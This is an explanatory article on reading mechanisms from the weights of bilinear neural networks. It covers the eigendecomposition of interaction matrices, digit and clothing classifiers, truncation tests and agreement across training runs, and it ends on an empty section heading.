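# Mechanisms read from the weights of bilinear image and language models

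## What does it mean to read a mechanism from the weights of a bilinear network?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, so every output depends only on the weights and the input. Any procedure a network has learned for telling a 3 from an 8 must therefore be in the weights, and a researcher could in principle find it there without showing the network a single image. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover such procedures, or mechanisms, began partly with that ambition. Most of its work is now on the numbers that appear inside a network while it processes data, because researchers can learn very little from the weights alone in the usual kinds of network.

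Bilinear networks replace one component of the usual design with a layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input. The layer's outputs are therefore quadratic functions, for which linear algebra has a complete theory. Reading a mechanism from the weights means choosing a quantity that the layer produces, such as the score for the digit 3, and calculating from the weights which input patterns raise or lower it and by how much. Researchers have done this for small image classifiers and, relying more on data, for language models of up to 335 million parameters.

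### Why an ordinary MLP resists

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and combines the results with a second matrix. Each of these intermediate numbers is called a neuron. The simplest common function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Transformers, the design behind current language models, alternate MLPs with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters.

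Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − b + c) from three input features. If b is 2 and c is 0, raising a from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, since the sum is still negative. If c is 2 instead, the same change raises the output by 1. The effect of a depends on b, and how it depends on b depends on c. With hundreds of features, the weights still show what each neuron adds up, but the effect of any one feature depends on all the others at once.

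Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes the difficulty as circular. A layer that applies an activation function such as ReLU to Wx can be written as Wx multiplied, neuron by neuron, by a "modifier vector" m(x). For a ReLU, m(x) is a string of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are on. To understand what the layer builds from its input, one needs to know how m(x) depends on that input. But the only general formula for m(x) divides the neurons' values after the activation function by their values before it, so using it requires running the layer that m(x) was meant to explain. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the problem geometrically, with a ReLU layer cutting the input space into polytopes and applying a different affine map (a matrix plus a constant) in each, so there is no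 single matrix to read.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) describe a second obstacle in *Weight-based Decomposition*. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons form a privileged set of axes. An analyst cannot replace them with a more meaningful set, or merge a few hundred neurons into one object, without changing what the layer computes.

Ordinary MLPs are hard, but not impossible, to read from their weights. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the quadratic function that best fits an ordinary MLP, and in the trained networks they examined, the fit explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. This quadratic is still an approximation, so reading it misses whatever the network does in the remaining few per cent. A bilinear layer is already quadratic, so it can be read without approximating it first.

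### From two weight vectors to a list of eigenvectors

A bilinear layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It is the simplest gated linear unit, a type of layer in which one linear function of the input scales another. Other gated linear units first pass one of the two through a nonlinear function. In Sharkey's terms, the modifier vector in a bilinear layer is Wx, a linear function of the input, which removes the circularity.

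Start with a single neuron. It has one row w from W and one row v from V, and it outputs the product of two dot products:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

Here wvᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ. The right-hand side multiplies out to the sum of wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs, so one weight for each pair fully describes the neuron's behaviour.

Half of that table is redundant. The entries (i, j) and (j, i) multiply the same product xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum matters, and replacing both with their average leaves the output unchanged. Formally, any square matrix M splits into a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part ½(M − Mᵀ). For an antisymmetric matrix A, the number xᵀAx equals its own negative, so it is zero for every x. Only the symmetric part counts. (It follows that W and V are interchangeable, as they must be, since the order of multiplication makes no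 difference.)

Next, sum over neurons. The layer usually ends in a linear output map, and the quantity of interest is the layer's value along some output direction u. That value is a weighted sum of the neurons, where the weight cₐ says how strongly neuron a feeds into u. If Sₐ is the symmetric table of neuron a, the tables add up in the same way:

output along u = xᵀQx, with Q = Σₐ cₐSₐ

Q is the interaction matrix for u. In a layer with 2,048 neurons and an input of width 512, the 2,048 products combine into one symmetric 512 by 512 matrix. ReLU neurons can't be combined this way, because a sum of ReLUs is not in general a function of any single matrix.

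The last step is the spectral theorem, which guarantees that a real symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors vᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ. (These vᵢ are new vectors, not rows of V.) Written in terms of them, Q is the sum of λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and so

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

Each term is the activation of one eigenvector, which is the square of the input's component along vᵢ, multiplied by λᵢ. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so their contributions add. The formula is exact for every input, and deriving it requires no input data.

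For example, if w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), both rows of the table wvᵀ are (1, −1). Averaging the off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, gives 0, so Q has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For x = (3, 1), the neuron's output is (3 + 1)(3 − 1) = 8. The eigenvectors of Q lie along the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Their activations are 1 · 3² = 9 and −1 · 1² = −1, which also sum to 8.

With one neuron, this is just the identity for a difference of squares. If we add a second neuron that computes x₁x₂, and the output direction weights it by 1.5, then Q has rows (1, 0.75) and (0.75, −1). Its eigenvalues are 1.25 and −1.25, with eigenvectors along (3, 1) and (1, −3). The input (3, 1) lies along the first eigenvector and has squared length 10, so that eigenvector's activation is 1.25 × 10 = 12.5. Adding the weighted neuron outputs gives the same value, 8 + 1.5 × 3 = 12.5. Neither eigenvector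 is a row of W or V. The calculation finds an input pattern that matters to the chosen output, even though the layer detects it using several neurons.

Some bilinear layers also add a constant (a bias) to each linear function before multiplying. Appending a 1 to the input vector lets the matrices include these constants, and the algebra is otherwise unchanged apart from one extra row and column. Most of the networks discussed here have no biases.

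### The sign of an eigenvector

The activation λ(vᵀx)² contains a square, so v and −v give identical results, as do x and −x. The sign of an eigenvector is therefore arbitrary. The pictures in this literature show an eigenvector of an image classifier as an image with positive regions in blue and negative regions in red, and swapping the colours changes nothing about the network. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg choose the sign that makes the blue regions resemble the images with the highest activations. This is a sensible convention, though it uses a little data in an otherwise data-free procedure.

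Whether two regions have the same colour or opposite colours does matter. Let v = (1, −1)/√2 and λ = 2, so that the first pixel is the positive region and the second the negative one. An image with only one pixel lit has activation 1, whichever pixel it is. With both lit, vᵀx is zero and so is the activation, much like the logical operation XOR. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that this cancelling lets some eigenvectors of a clothing classifier work as edge detectors, which respond strongly only when one side of a boundary is bright and the other is not.

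The sign of λ alone determines whether a match counts for or against the output. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue can never lower the score, so all the evidence against a digit has to come through eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. Squaring also makes the activation equally high for the positive and negative regions of an eigenvector, even though these may pick out two different things, such as two slants of the same stroke. Directions that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and the eigendecomposition doesn't rule them out.

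### Which output, and how many eigenvectors

The calculation needs an output direction u. In a shallow classifier the choice is easy, because the network's last step takes the dot product of its internal vector with one fixed vector per class. The vector for the digit 3 is called the unembedding direction of 3, and moving the internal vector along it raises that digit's score. A language model has one unembedding direction for each token (a word or word fragment in its vocabulary). Interaction matrices can also be added and subtracted. As Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition*, subtracting one output's matrix from another's gives a symmetric matrix, so the same method applies to the difference between two outputs, such as the digits 3 and 5.

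An input of width 512 yields up to 512 eigenvectors for every output direction, which is too many to explain a digit well. The approach is useful only if a few of them account for nearly all of the output, meaning that the interaction matrix Q is approximately low-rank. Truncation tests this by deleting all but the largest eigenvalues and measuring how well the model still performs. Keeping the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values gives the closest possible approximation to Q for that number of eigenvectors, but the network's behaviour also depends on its inputs. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1 contributes 10 to the output if typical inputs have (vᵀx)² = 100, while one with eigenvalue 1 contributes only 1 if they have (vᵀx)² = 1. The eigenvalues therefore give a likely order of importance, which can be confirmed only by running the model on real data.

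In a deep language model, even choosing u is difficult, because the middle layers write intermediate results for later layers to use, and these need not line up with the unembedding directions. Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as negation words. In their most detailed study, of a TinyStories model, they used dictionaries four times as wide as the activations and allowed 30 active features at a time. With one SAE on a layer's input and another on its output, they could rewrite the interaction matrix as a table of feature pairs, which they used to find a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". The interactions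 in such a table come from the weights, but the features were learned from about 150 million tokens of text.

### Weights against activations

Activation-based methods study a model through its internal activations or outputs on some set of inputs. SAEs, used on their own, are the standard example. Transcoders, which learn a sparse substitute for an MLP by predicting its output from its input, are another. These methods work on the models people use and have found many readable features. Pearce and colleagues object that SAEs show which features are present but not how the layer forms them. They also worry that a description fitted to one dataset may fail on inputs from elsewhere. A weight-based method analyzes the parameters directly, so it doesn't depend on a dataset, but it also doesn't account for which inputs are common. For example, the interaction matrix includes weights for pixel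 pairs that never light up in any real digit, and doesn't distinguish them from pairs that do.

In practice, a method that decomposes weights can still depend on data. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue for analysing parameters because a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates, which makes it hard to use a transcoder to edit the weights precisely or predict behaviour on unfamiliar data. Their method splits the weight matrices of an ordinary four-layer language model, with 67 million parameters, into many simple pieces that add up to the original. But they find the pieces by optimising over text, looking for a split in which each stretch of text needs only a few pieces and the rest can be removed without harm, even when an adversary chooses which to remove.

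Given u, a formula decomposes a bilinear layer exactly from its weights. This is about as close to a fully weight-based analysis as anyone has come with a useful nonlinear layer. The method requires a network with bilinear layers and is exact for only one layer at a time. The formula does not cover attention or further layers.

### Where the idea came from, and the networks studied

Bilinear layers predate efforts to interpret them. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated layers, including a bilinear one, as the MLP of a transformer. On the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE, the bilinear layer scored 73.81, compared with 74.56 for SwiGLU, which uses a smooth gate called Swish. Shazeer did not explain why gating helped.

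Three years later, a note by Sharkey proposed using the layer for interpretability. Sharkey showed that the layer can be written with linear operations and a single third-order tensor (a three-dimensional table with one slice for each neuron), and used this to derive an explicit formula for a one-layer transformer with both attention and a bilinear MLP. Earlier work of this kind had covered only transformers without MLPs. Sharkey also suggested ways to analyse the tensor, such as looking at its largest entries or applying a higher-order version of singular value decomposition, but did not test on trained networks whether any of them would produce something understandable.

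Pearce, Dooms and Rigg ran the first such experiments in June 2024, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The October 2024 paper, written with José Oramas and Sharkey, extended them and appeared at ICLR 2025. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) still count only "a handful of very recent works" that apply interpretability analysis to this multilinear structure.

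The two 2024 papers cover image networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, its counterpart for clothing. They also cover language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text.

| Network | Size | Training data | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one bilinear layer | width 300 unless varied | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Pearce, Dooms and Rigg |
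| Classifier, two bilinear layers | width 300 | MNIST | Pearce, Dooms and Rigg |
| Classifier, one bilinear layer | several widths | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Pearce and colleagues |
| Transformer, one layer | 22 million parameters | TinyStories | Pearce, Dooms and Rigg |
| Transformer, six layers | about 33 million parameters | TinyStories | Pearce and colleagues |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 162 million parameters | FineWeb | Pearce and colleagues |
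| Transformer, 16 layers | 335 million parameters | FineWeb | Pearce and colleagues |

The TinyStories models are designed to make their weights easy to read. Both have a vocabulary of 4,096 lower-case tokens, and the one-layer model also omits normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers apply between layers.

The natural baseline for judging any drop in performance is SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists as a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. In six-layer TinyStories models, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss (prediction error) of 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU after equal epochs, and the gap nearly vanished when both trained for the same time. In *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Logan Riggs trained models of roughly 500 million parameters on FineWeb and found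 the two kinds of MLP "basically the same", though those runs stopped at a fixed loss and used settings others had tuned for a smaller, conventional model.

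## What do the weights of bilinear MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers show?

Image classifiers are the easiest networks on which to try the eigenvector calculation, because each class supplies an output direction and a researcher can view each eigenvector as an image. MNIST images are 28 by 28 grids of greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers, and Fashion-MNIST uses the same format for ten kinds of clothing. The eigenvectors mostly look like pen strokes for the digits and outlines for the clothes, though some are misleading when read alone.

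### From an eigenvector to a picture

In the classifier that Pearce and colleagues studied in October 2024, an embedding matrix E turns the 784 pixel values p into a vector x = Ep of width 512, a bilinear layer with 512 neurons processes x, and a linear head turns the result into ten scores, the highest of which decides the class. They had used the same design with a width of 300 in June 2024. Both versions classify about 98% of unseen digits correctly, and both were trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random noise, which makes the pictures easier to read.

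The bilinear layer is the only nonlinear part of the network, so the quadratic formula describes the whole network. The score for a digit is exactly the sum of that digit's eigenvector activations.

An eigenvector v is a list of 512 numbers that mean nothing to the eye. But its activation depends on the input only through vᵀx, and

vᵀx = vᵀEp = (Eᵀv)ᵀp

The vector Eᵀv has one number per pixel, so one can draw it as a blue and red picture. The activation on a given input is λ times the square of the dot product of this picture and the input. The picture therefore shows everything the eigenvector responds to. Empty background in MNIST has the value zero and adds nothing to the dot product, so a red region matters only where the input has ink.

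Because the network has no biases, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every vᵀx and quadruples all ten scores. Their order stays the same, so overall brightness does not affect the predicted class.

### The strokes of a 5

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 are large enough to matter. The largest positive one is 0.14 and the most negative is −0.18. The first two positive eigenvectors both respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, at slightly different positions. Pearce and colleagues compare them to Gabor filters, small striped patches that image-processing software uses to detect lines of a given orientation and position. The next two positive eigenvectors respond to the bottom segment of the 5.

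They found the negative eigenvectors "somewhat less intuitive". Most of them match ink that a 5 shouldn't have. One responds to an upward curve in the top right quadrant, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke, so an image with that curve gets a lower score for 5.

The October paper contains similar pictures for the digits 2, 4 and 6.

| Digit | Largest positive eigenvalue | Largest negative eigenvalue | What the pictures show, according to Pearce and colleagues |
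|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.15 | The first positive eigenvector matches the bottom part of the digit |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.22 | The first negative eigenvector matches a pattern that would probably make the digit a 9 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.18 | Positive eigenvectors match the top stroke and the bottom segment; a negative one matches a curve in the top right |
| 6 | 0.15 | −0.17 | The second positive eigenvector matches the whole digit |

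In all four rows, the eigenvalue furthest from zero is negative, so anyone who looked only at the patterns that raise a digit's score would miss it. The gap is wide for the 4, and the strongest term in its matrix is evidence that the digit is really a 9.

The June paper has pictures for all ten digits, so a reader can check that the readable ones weren't cherry-picked. The leading positive eigenvector resembles the full digit for 0, 2, 3 and 6, and emphasises certain parts for 4 and 5. This description depends somewhat on how the leading eigenvector is chosen. In the June overview, Pearce and colleagues ranked eigenvectors by their average activation on images instead of by eigenvalue, so the choice used data as well as weights. They note that this ranking favours more complete-looking pictures, which overlap more with the inputs. The effect is probably modest, because the eigenvector with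 the highest average activation often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

The researchers also wrote the descriptions themselves, judging by eye. No one tested whether people who hadn't been told the class could say what a picture showed, which would have been easy with ten digits.

### Outlines of clothes

On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors concentrate on small areas, such as the neck and sleeves of shirts, pullovers and coats, or the gap between the legs of trousers. They rarely look like whole garments. This is likely because many garments fill the same central part of the image, so brightness there does little to separate a coat from a pullover, and the useful evidence is along the edges.

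The gap between trouser legs shows how a squared sum can detect an edge. Suppose an image has only three columns, for the left leg, the gap and the right leg, and an eigenvector has the entries (1, −2, 1). Trousers light up the outer columns, (1, 0, 1), so the weighted sum is 2 and its square is 4. A dress fills all three columns, (1, 1, 1), so the sum and its square are 0, even though the dress covers every pixel that the trousers cover.

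The same picture also gives 4 for a garment that fills only the middle column, (0, 1, 0), because the sum is −2 and squaring removes the sign. An eigenvector for the trouser gap therefore responds equally to trousers and to a thin vertical strip where the gap should be. Training would probably do little to correct this as long as few garments in the data look like a strip. The network could then mistake a strip for trousers in unfamiliar images, and a reader who knows about the square can predict this from the picture.

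### A top eigenvector for 1 that responds to 4s

For the June network, Pearce and colleagues plotted the three largest positive and three largest negative eigenvectors for the digit 1, each beside the three images that activate it most. All three images for the largest positive eigenvector are 4s, which is the clearest reason not to trust a single picture.

The score for the digit 1 is a sum over its eigenvectors, so the first eigenvector's activation on 4s doesn't show that the network confuses 1s with 4s or that the eigenvector belongs to another class. The largest negative eigenvector for the digit 1 responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks. Pearce and colleagues expect it to cancel the first eigenvector's activation on 4s. The remaining positive eigenvectors contain shapes like a 1 at different slants.

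As an invented example, suppose the positive eigenvector contributes 4 points on a typical 1 and 9 on a typical 4, since a 4 has more ink that overlaps with the picture. If the negative eigenvector contributes 0 on the 1 and −8 on the 4, the totals are 4 for the 1 and 1 for the 4. The 1 correctly scores higher, even though the positive eigenvector contributes more than twice as much on the 4.

Pearce and colleagues call this cancellation likely. A direct test would add the two activations over all the 4s in the test set, or delete the negative eigenvector and count how many 4s the network then classifies as 1s. Still, this example shows that the eigenvectors of one matrix don't work as separate detectors. The network can use a broad positive pattern because a negative one corrects it, so the two must be read together. Displays of only the top eigenvector for each digit, like those Pearce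 and colleagues give for 0, 1, 5 and 6 on their summary page, are good illustrations but poor evidence of what the network computes.

The weights alone show a positive picture and a negative picture with a horizontal line. Researchers had to run the network on data to see that the positive one fires hardest on 4s.

Comparing a digit with the other classes can also change how its eigenvectors should be read. The softmax function, which turns the ten scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them, so adding the same symmetric matrix to the interaction matrices of all ten digits could change every eigenvector without changing any prediction. Such a shared matrix is probably small in these networks, because it would improve no prediction and weight decay penalizes the extra weight. But an image of a 4 can score fairly high as a 1 and still be classified correctly if it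 scores higher as a 4. To see why the network prefers one digit to another, one should therefore decompose the difference between their matrices.

### Two predictions taken apart

The same sums can explain a single prediction. Each digit's score for a given image splits into activations, which one can sort by size and match to the pictures, as Pearce and colleagues did for two test images.

The first image is a badly drawn 5 that the network classifies correctly. It matches positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally, with peak activations of roughly 3 to 4, so positive evidence alone would barely separate the three classes. The network chooses 5 because the negative eigenvectors lower the scores for 6 and 8 more. The strongest negative eigenvector contributes −0.72 for 5, −2.09 for 6 and −2.51 for 8.

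The second is a 2 that looks like a 7, and the network classifies it as a 7. The negative eigenvectors contribute little, less than 1 point at their strongest for any of the three leading digits. The top eigenvector for 7 has an activation of 4.67, while no eigenvector for 2 or 8 has one above 1.81. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to how the digit is drawn. Its top stroke is flatter and its long stroke more upright than in most 2s, and the eigenvectors for 2 respond mainly to a curved top and a bottom line, which are both only partly present.

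In each account, it is exact that these activations add up to these scores. The rest is an interpretation of pictures, which can be tested by changing the image. If the account of the 2 is right, drawing in the missing bottom line should raise the score for 2 by a calculable amount and perhaps change the answer. Two images also can't show how often the network relies on suppression. The authors concede that such explanations are generally harder for people to read than those of other methods, but see an advantage in basing them entirely on the weights.

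### Directions shared by several digits

Pearce and colleagues also derived output directions from the weights instead of the classes, using a higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD). An ordinary singular value decomposition writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple terms, ordered by strength. HOSVD applies this to a bilinear layer by flattening each output's 512 by 512 interaction matrix into a row of 262,144 numbers and stacking the rows into a table. Each term then consists of an output direction, an interaction matrix and a strength, the singular value. Each term's interaction matrix is a weighted combination of the original ones, so it has its own eigenvectors.

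Each of these matrices can affect many digits at once. The strongest term, with singular value 0.63, separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly the 5. The second, with singular value 0.56, also separates vertical from horizontal lines, but mostly in the top half of the image. It also divides the digits by whether the top stroke starts or ends on the left or the right.

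This shows that a vertical stroke is evidence for several digits and against several others. That is hard to see in the lists for single digits, because a separate decomposition for each digit would record the same stroke repeatedly under different labels. The division also fits what one would expect of handwriting, although the calculation had no built-in information about lines.

The gain on MNIST is small, however. One digit, such as 5 or 6, sometimes dominates a direction, and the weaker directions highlight parts of digits that seem meaningful but are hard to describe. Pearce and colleagues conclude that the results are not much easier to interpret than those for single digits. A person can look at all ten MNIST classes, but Pearce and colleagues expect the technique to become more useful, and to need more computation, as the number of output classes grows.

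### Mixed and split features

Polysemanticity is one of two reasons Pearce and colleagues give for why an eigenvector may not correspond to one thing that a person would recognise. For example, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 has a blue region shaped like a 1 at one slope and a red region shaped like a 1 at another.

Algebra shows why a network might mix two patterns in one eigenvector. Let a and b be the amounts of two patterns in an image, both evidence for the same digit. The network could compute a² + b² with two eigenvectors, or (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab with one. If no image contains both patterns, as no handwritten 1 has two slopes, then ab is always zero and the two formulas agree on all the data. Training then does not favor the formula that keeps the patterns separate, and the other needs fewer eigenvectors.

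The authors illustrate the danger with hypothetical MNIST digits that each occupy a single quadrant of the image. For such images, they would expect eigenvectors that contain a separate feature in each quadrant. They expect the problem to be worse in language models, because any given text contains only a few of the many possible words, so most pairs of features rarely occur together.

The second reason is that eigenvectors of the interaction matrix must be orthogonal, while the strokes of a digit need not be. Suppose the network weights two unit patterns s and t equally, and they have nonzero overlap c = sᵀt, as the same stroke in two neighbouring positions might. Its interaction matrix is then ssᵀ + ttᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by s + t gives (1 + c)(s + t), and multiplying it by s − t gives (1 − c)(s − t). The eigenvectors are therefore the sum and difference of the two patterns, not s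 and t themselves.

With an overlap of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The first picture is a blurred average of both strokes, and the second, nine times weaker, is blue along one stroke and red along the other. A viewer could mistake them for a general stroke detector and an edge detector, when the network has two equal stroke detectors. A similar effect may explain the two shifted top strokes of the 5, although the published pictures can't confirm it. Eigenvectors of the same digit have to be orthogonal only before the projection to pixels, and eigenvectors of different digits can overlap freely.

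The June paper proposed addressing this by studying which eigenvectors tend to activate together, which requires data, and left that for future work. In October Pearce and colleagues added that eigenvectors are not guaranteed to have a single meaning, even when a few of them dominate. They expect orthogonality to cause the most problems when many eigenvalues are large. This should be less of a problem for MNIST, where a few eigenvectors per digit preserve nearly all of the accuracy. Pearce and colleagues suggested applying sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to the weights, so that the patterns it finds need not be orthogonal.

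A follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), learns a dictionary of quadratic features from a network's activations. This requires input data, so the method loses an advantage of the classifier's eigenvectors, which can be computed from the weights alone.

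## Do a few eigenvectors carry the classifier's computation?

An eigenvector can look like a pen stroke and still have little effect on the network's answers. Only a test on images can show how many more digits the network would get wrong without it. Separately trained networks might also have eigenvectors that look different, in which case the strokes would partly be a result of chance in one training run.

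### Deleting most of the eigenvectors

The June 2024 classifier has width 300, so each digit has 300 eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues kept only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues for each digit and measured accuracy on held-out images. With ten eigenvectors per digit, positive and negative combined, accuracy fell by less than 1%. The loss of accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more.

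To follow most of the network's decisions, a reader can therefore look at 100 pictures instead of 3,000. But the full network misclassifies only about two images in 100, so a drop in accuracy of just under one percentage point could increase its errors by almost half.

In October Pearce and colleagues repeated the test at widths of 30, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000, with five training runs each. Accuracy after keeping only the first few eigenvectors was very similar at every width, although the narrow networks were somewhat more low-rank. Ten eigenvectors are a third of the full set for a digit in the narrowest network and 1% in the widest. The number needed for each digit therefore seems to depend mainly on the task and only slightly on network size.

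Pearce and colleagues plot their results by width as curves. The only result they state in words is a 0.01% drop in accuracy after keeping "only a handful" of eigenvectors, which is one image out of MNIST's 10,000 test images. They don't say how many eigenvectors they kept or which width this result is for, so the June result is safer to quote.

Accuracy also understates the effect of truncation, which changes all ten scores for every image, because an image counts as an error only if a wrong digit scores highest. Measuring how far the scores move would be a stricter test. The networks were easy to truncate partly because weight decay during training pushed their many small eigenvalues towards zero.

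### Do separate training runs find the same pictures?

To compare the eigenvectors of two networks, one has to compare their pixel pictures Eᵀv, because networks that compute the same function can have completely different eigenvectors. Suppose we rotate a network's internal vector by a rotation matrix R, replacing the embedding E with RE and the weight matrices W and V with WRᵀ and VRᵀ. The network still computes the same function, because RᵀR is the identity and the rotations cancel. Each eigenvector v becomes Rv, but its pixel picture doesn't change, because (RE)ᵀRv = Eᵀv.

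Pearce and colleagues measured agreement with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its sign doesn't matter here because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary.

In June, Pearce and colleagues matched each positive eigenvector of a width-300 network with its closest counterpart in other networks, averaging over five random initialisations per size. Between networks of the same width, the similarity was around 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors of each digit. Between a width-30 and a width-300 network, it was 0.5 to 0.6 for the top eigenvectors. In October, they compared eigenvectors by rank (first with first, second with second) in networks of equal width. The similarity of the top eigenvector was between 0.8 and 0.9, and generally higher in wider networks.

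Comparing eigenvectors by rank is a stricter test than searching for the best match. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small difference in training can swap their order, and networks with the same two eigenvectors will then appear to disagree. Searching for the best match avoids this problem but inflates the similarity a little, because it takes the highest value from many candidates.

A similarity of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, is well above chance in 784 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. Pearce and colleagues also show two eigenvectors for the digit 3 that look alike despite only moderate similarity. A narrow network can't copy a wide one's picture exactly, because every picture Eᵀv is a combination of the rows of E. At width 30, all its pictures lie in a 30-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space.

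Random directions are a weak baseline, however. Eigenvectors from any two MNIST networks will be smooth and concentrated in the middle of the image, so they would overlap somewhat even if the networks had learned quite different strokes. A better baseline would be the similarity between the top eigenvectors of two different digits in the same network. If a 3 and an 8 reach 0.5, then a similarity of 0.5 between the narrow and wide networks would be weak evidence that they learned similar strokes, but 0.9 would still be strong evidence.

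### Why training might settle on a few directions

A simplified model of training offers a possible reason for both the low rank and the agreement. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, an interaction matrix Q, written as a product UVᵀ, learns to match a fixed target matrix by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The target is a sum of terms with strengths sᵢ, as in a singular value decomposition, and cᵢ is the amount of term i that the network has learned so far. If training starts from small weights that line up with these terms, then

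dcᵢ/dt = (aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(sᵢ − cᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how far U and V already extend along term i. The equation for one term doesn't contain any other term, so the network learns each of them independently.

When U and V are balanced, aᵢ² and bᵢ² both equal cᵢ, and the rate becomes 2cᵢ(sᵢ − cᵢ). A small cᵢ then grows exponentially at a rate proportional to sᵢ, so a term twice as strong emerges about twice as fast. Adding weight decay of strength γ changes the rate to 2cᵢ(sᵢ − γ − cᵢ). Terms weaker than γ then shrink to zero and only stronger terms survive, whatever the random starting point. That would give every run the same short list of eigenvectors.

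Unlike this model, the real classifier learns from labelled images rather than from a target matrix, its ten digits share the same neurons, and its random starting weights aren't aligned with any particular directions. The derivation makes it plausible that a few directions would dominate, but it can't predict how many.

### Eigenvectors of a layer that is almost bilinear

If the pictures came from the exact algebra of a bilinear layer and nothing else, a small change to the layer should spoil them. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tested a layer of this kind. They wanted to keep the readable weights of a bilinear layer while training as efficiently as the usual gated layers. Their function, called Signed Quadratic Shrink or SQS, acts on one of the two linear functions before the multiplication:

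σ(z) = (z − 0.01 sgn z) / (1 + 0.5|z|)

Here sgn z is the sign of z, 1 or −1. If both constants were zero, σ(z) would equal z and the layer would be bilinear. With these settings, σ is nearly linear for small inputs and flattens for large ones. An input of 0.1 gives about 0.09, an input of 1 gives 0.66, and no input gives more than 2.

Abohwo and Mosen trained one-layer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and decomposed their interaction matrices as if the layers were bilinear. The leading eigenvectors again looked like digits and garments, and a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear network, averaged over five runs, and no similarity fell below 0.5.

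This similarity is higher than the 0.8 to 0.9 that Pearce and colleagues found between two bilinear networks, so it can't simply mean that SQS preserves the bilinear solution. The two studies used different training settings, and Abohwo and Mosen don't report how similar two of their own bilinear runs were. We would need that number to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from SQS and how much from chance.

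The study also used a four-layer TinyStories transformer, but only to compare prediction error, so there are no language-model eigenvectors in the study. The performance tests used different networks from the eigenvector comparison, including two-layer networks for images.

| Layer | MNIST loss / accuracy | Fashion-MNIST loss / accuracy | TinyStories loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.143 / 97.8% | 0.567 / 84.6% | 1.907 |
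| SQS | 0.083 / 97.9% | 0.389 / 86.2% | 1.902 |
| SwiGLU | 0.073 / 97.8% | 0.361 / 86.8% | 1.904 |
| GELU gate | 0.068 / 97.9% | 0.360 / 86.8% | 1.906 |

SQS clearly beat the bilinear layer on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, Abohwo and Mosen say at one point that SQS had the lowest final loss, but the SwiGLU and GELU versions have lower final losses in their results. The differences on TinyStories are too small to rank the layers.

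The decomposition is not exact for SQS, because the eigenvector activations add up to the score the network would give without the flattening. A strong match to a stroke counts for less in the real network than in the decomposition. Abohwo and Mosen ran no truncation test to find out how much this matters. One could replace the trained SQS layer with its top ten quadratic terms per digit and count the errors.

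### A network with a hidden rule

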